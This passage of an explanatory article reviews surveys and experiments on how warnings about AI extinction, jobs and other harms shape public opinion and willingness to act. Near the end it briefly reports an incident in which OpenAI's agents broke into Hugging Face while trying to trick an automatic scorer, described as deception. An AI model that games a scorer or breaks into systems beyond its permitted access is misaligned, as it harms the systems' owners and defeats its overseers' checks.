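Participants did not clearly become more worried about losing control of AI. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the answers fit a real change with how well they fit no change. The factors favoured a change by about 147,000 to 1 for views of AI's social effect and about 37 to 1 for safety testing, but the result for loss of control was inconclusive. To avoid repetition, the researchers had asked different loss-of-control questions before and after, which makes a small change harder to detect. Still, a text can evidently turn people against AI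 in general more easily than it convinces them of the particular danger it describes. The US National Science Foundation and the South Korean government funded the study, and neither has an obvious interest in how campaigners word their warnings.

### Wanting rules

In May 2024, Risa Palm, Justin Kingsland and Toby Bolsen tested whether news coverage affects support for AI and for regulating it. They published the results in *Science Communication* in 2025. One group of Americans read a mock news article of about 400 words on the benefits of AI, another read one on its risks, and a third read only a one-sentence definition. Everyone then answered questions on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows how far each article moved the average answer from the third group's.

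| Opinion | Article on benefits | Article on risks |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have good effects on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| The benefits of AI outweigh the risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Federal regulation of AI is important | No clear change | +0.21 |
| Scientists should understand all possible problems before releasing more AI | No clear change | +0.31 |

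The bad news had more effect than the good news, and both affected people's opinions of AI more than their support for government regulation. Support for regulation may have changed less partly because it was already high. The article on risks also lowered people's faith that science solves more problems than it creates, which someone campaigning for safety research might not want.

The article on risks covered errors, surveillance, unfeeling robots and pupils who never learn to write, so this experiment did not test the extinction warning. An earlier experiment by Bingaman and colleagues came closer. Some participants read a single sentence saying that AI "could spell the end of humanity", among other dangers. Of these, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who read no such message. One sentence is probably too short to have much effect.

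Palm and colleagues ended the survey early for anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The third group had no article to read, so its hasty members stayed in, which could have slightly distorted comparisons with that group. This does not affect the difference between the two articles, which was 1.2 points on the first question. Georgia State University paid for the survey.

People may also want rules for AI without believing it will cause a catastrophe. In July and August 2026, the opinion research firm Engagious held group dial tests with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants usually turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) says that participants supported six policies whether or not they worried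 about future catastrophes. The policies included government tests of AI systems, a duty to report incidents, and a "kill switch" for emergencies.

Conservatives preferred these specific measures to "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals doubted that the rules would work, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" The groups were small and not randomly sampled, and Engagious gives no numbers, so the sessions can suggest why people react as they do but not how many would. Engagious does not name a client. It wanted a message that would build support for safety rules, and it judged the opposing script's arguments weak, so someone with the opposite aim should repeat the exercise before anyone relies on that judgment.

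### Being willing to act

Two larger studies asked which messages would get people to do something, and in both of them extinction came last.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The messages covered six themes, with three on each, and were tested on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. Jobs ranked first, followed by children and then weapons of mass destruction. Inequality, mental health and extinction were more often picked as the least persuasive, and extinction ranked last. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth.

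This method ranks messages well because people cannot call all of them excellent. But one message has to come last, even if all 18 would persuade people to sign. The test also recorded which message people picked, not what they did. People can find an argument compelling even when it gives them no reason to worry, as they did with the music argument. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs, the winning theme, but rarely saw their own job as a political matter and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

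Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk. Their co-authors come from Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They have a preferred strategy, but they consider the risk serious and want policies that reduce it, so they do not seem to have started out hostile to the extinction warning.

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, published a randomised trial of 3,467 British adults in March 2026. Participants read about different harms from AI, and the researchers scored each harm on an index of how willing participants were to act. Environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. This appears to be the British study that Andrew Ng cited when he complained about campaigners testing messages.

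Since the top harm scored exactly 100, the index probably measures each harm against that one. A score of 14 does not mean that 14% of readers would act, and a low score could go with a fair amount of willingness. By the end of the trial, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. Signing is better evidence than a promise to sign, though it takes only seconds, and the total does not show which harm prompted the signatures.

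Other results from the trial may explain why extinction did badly. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, and people were more willing to act on harms that are happening now and on harms to others whom they feel responsible for. It is hard to be angry about an extinction that nobody has caused yet, though campaigners might change that by how they describe the threat. When Jacob Coxon accused companies of "gambling with our lives", he was describing something that identifiable people are doing today. A trial that presents extinction as a future event does not test that message.

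It is unclear who paid for the trial. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Nadel (2025), the director of Social Change Lab, appealed for about $53,000 to run such experiments, but had raised nothing with 15 days to go. The organisation's other funders that year included the Joseph Rowntree Foundation and the Climate Emergency Fund. The researchers had registered their plans in advance, which limits how far anyone could have steered the result, though a climate funder might be pleased that environmental damage came first. Nadel warned that messages that work in a controlled setting may fail to mobilise anyone outside it.

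Jobs won easily in the American study but scored only 58 in the British one. The difference could come from the countries or from the lists of themes, since the American list didn't include an environmental theme, which was the winner in Britain. The two studies' results on extinction agree despite different methods and countries, which makes that finding more credible than either study alone would.

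Events outside the laboratory support the same conclusion, though less clearly than campaigners suggest. PauseAI, which campaigns against extinction risk, held its largest protest in London in February 2026, and about 300 people came. Around the same time, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a data centre planned for a small town in Pennsylvania, and the project did not go ahead. The two numbers are hard to compare, though, because signing a petition takes a minute and marching through London takes most of a day.

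### Whether extinction stories distract from present harms

In 2017, Robert Hart doubted the objection that extinction warnings draw attention away from present harms, but he had only anecdotes as evidence. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the objection in 2025 in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They showed participants news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms, or its benefits.

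Headlines about AI catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias. In every group, people worried much more about the immediate harms than about catastrophe. So raising concern about one danger from AI does not seem to reduce concern about others, at least in the minutes after reading a headline.

This answers the objection about the public but not James O'Sullivan's complaint about politicians' time. A committee can hold only so many hearings a year, and an experiment on newspaper readers can't show how it will divide them among topics. Hoes and Gilardi's result also weakens the other side's hope that making people anxious about jobs will make them anxious about extinction. If the two kinds of worry are separate, raising one may not raise the other.

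### Should campaigners lead with extinction?

Trippenbach and colleagues think campaigners should start with jobs and children. They give three psychological reasons why warnings about extinction fail: people push away reminders of death, underestimate growth that keeps doubling, and find it hard to care about something unconnected to their own lives. They take these ideas from research on other subjects and acknowledge that nobody has directly tested them on messages about AI.

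Their strategy depends on laws prompted by other harms from AI also reducing the risk that a system escapes control. If parents demanded new laws because teenagers had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots, those laws might require safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would help against that risk too. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this with environmental policy, where separate worries about air, wildlife and energy grew into one agenda. They admit that the public might instead be satisfied with age limits on chatbots, and the campaign might end there.

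Campaigners who lead with extinction do not seem to have answered these two studies directly, but some of their arguments bear on the results. Soares argued in a 2025 essay that people who fear extinction should say so plainly, because listeners take their cue from whether the speaker seems embarrassed. If he is right, a written message on a survey site lacks much of what persuades people. The newcomers at Harvard are some evidence for his view, although they had chosen to come.

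Another reply is that a campaign does not always need wide public support. ControlAI, a British group, had a team of three when it persuaded more than 100 parliamentarians from several parties to back AI safety measures publicly, and it talked to them about extinction. A legislator who will spend half an hour on the argument is more like the Harvard audience than like someone choosing between slogans. But a politician risks little by backing a statement, and voting for a law that powerful companies oppose is harder without voters who care about the issue.

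The two sides disagree partly because they want different things. Trippenbach and colleagues would count tests and audits as a success. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide halt, and anger about chatbots and children seems unlikely to lead to a treaty against superintelligence. Supporters of such a treaty need people to believe in the danger it is meant to prevent, even if fewer people can be persuaded of it.

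Ng's charge of saying whatever will sway the public applies to someone who talks about jobs while privately fearing extinction, but not to someone who fears both and mentions both.

Engagious tried this combination in a script that began with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then covered recent incidents and future catastrophes, and finished with the six policies. The firm reports that this sequence worked with men and women of both ideologies. It does not report trying the same points in another order, so the sessions do not show that starting with jobs made the difference.

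A vivid story may help convey any of these dangers. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* reports a comparison in which the most compelling narrative was about one identifiable victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed. That story was fictional and set in the future, while the others came from news reports, so people can evidently find a danger compelling before it has happened. But the story was about misuse and had a human culprit, which a story about loss of control would lack.

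### Whether the older results still hold

The American and British rankings date from before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and before the resignations and warnings of September. Engagious's test is the only one here that spans the attack, but it is also the least rigorous. Its researchers told participants in the first round, on 28 and 29 July, to take catastrophic risks seriously because Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

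In the August sessions, the researchers replaced the three executives with the story of the attack. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the story had "a sizable persuasive effect" and that people who heard it no longer treated the future dangers as fearmongering. Many compared it to films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

The August script differed in other ways too. It admitted that the danger sounds like science fiction, which may have made some doubters less resistant, and it replaced a weak argument that AI makes people stupid with a stronger one that it is dehumanising. So nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the attack. According to Engagious, the story also involved the AI "engaging in deception". The agents were trying to trick an automatic scorer, but a listener would probably imagine something more sinister.

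Even so, the result is what the older research would lead us to expect. AI Impacts had found that an appeal to experts did worst. Extinction messages about AI do not change opinions, but *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, did. Trippenbach and colleagues explain the difference by noting that viewers in 1983 already knew about Hiroshima, and many remembered the bombing of other cities. By the same reasoning, a real incident should make loss of control easier to imagine, though the attack on Hugging Face killed nobody and was far less serious than Hiroshima.

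The rankings may also follow the news. During Social Change Lab's trial, a scandal broke over Grok, a chatbot that people were using to make sexual images of others without their consent. In the week of heaviest coverage, participants expressed much more anger about child safety in their written answers. If one week's news can have that effect, September's warnings could have moved extinction up the list, and a few months with less coverage could move it down again.

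Messages about jobs, children and the environment probably still work better, because the July and September polls gave little sign that people's worries had moved away from their own lives. The number of people who dismiss loss of control as a film plot may have changed. No published trial appears to have repeated the British or American test since September, and testing the same messages on a new sample would be a cheap way to find out.
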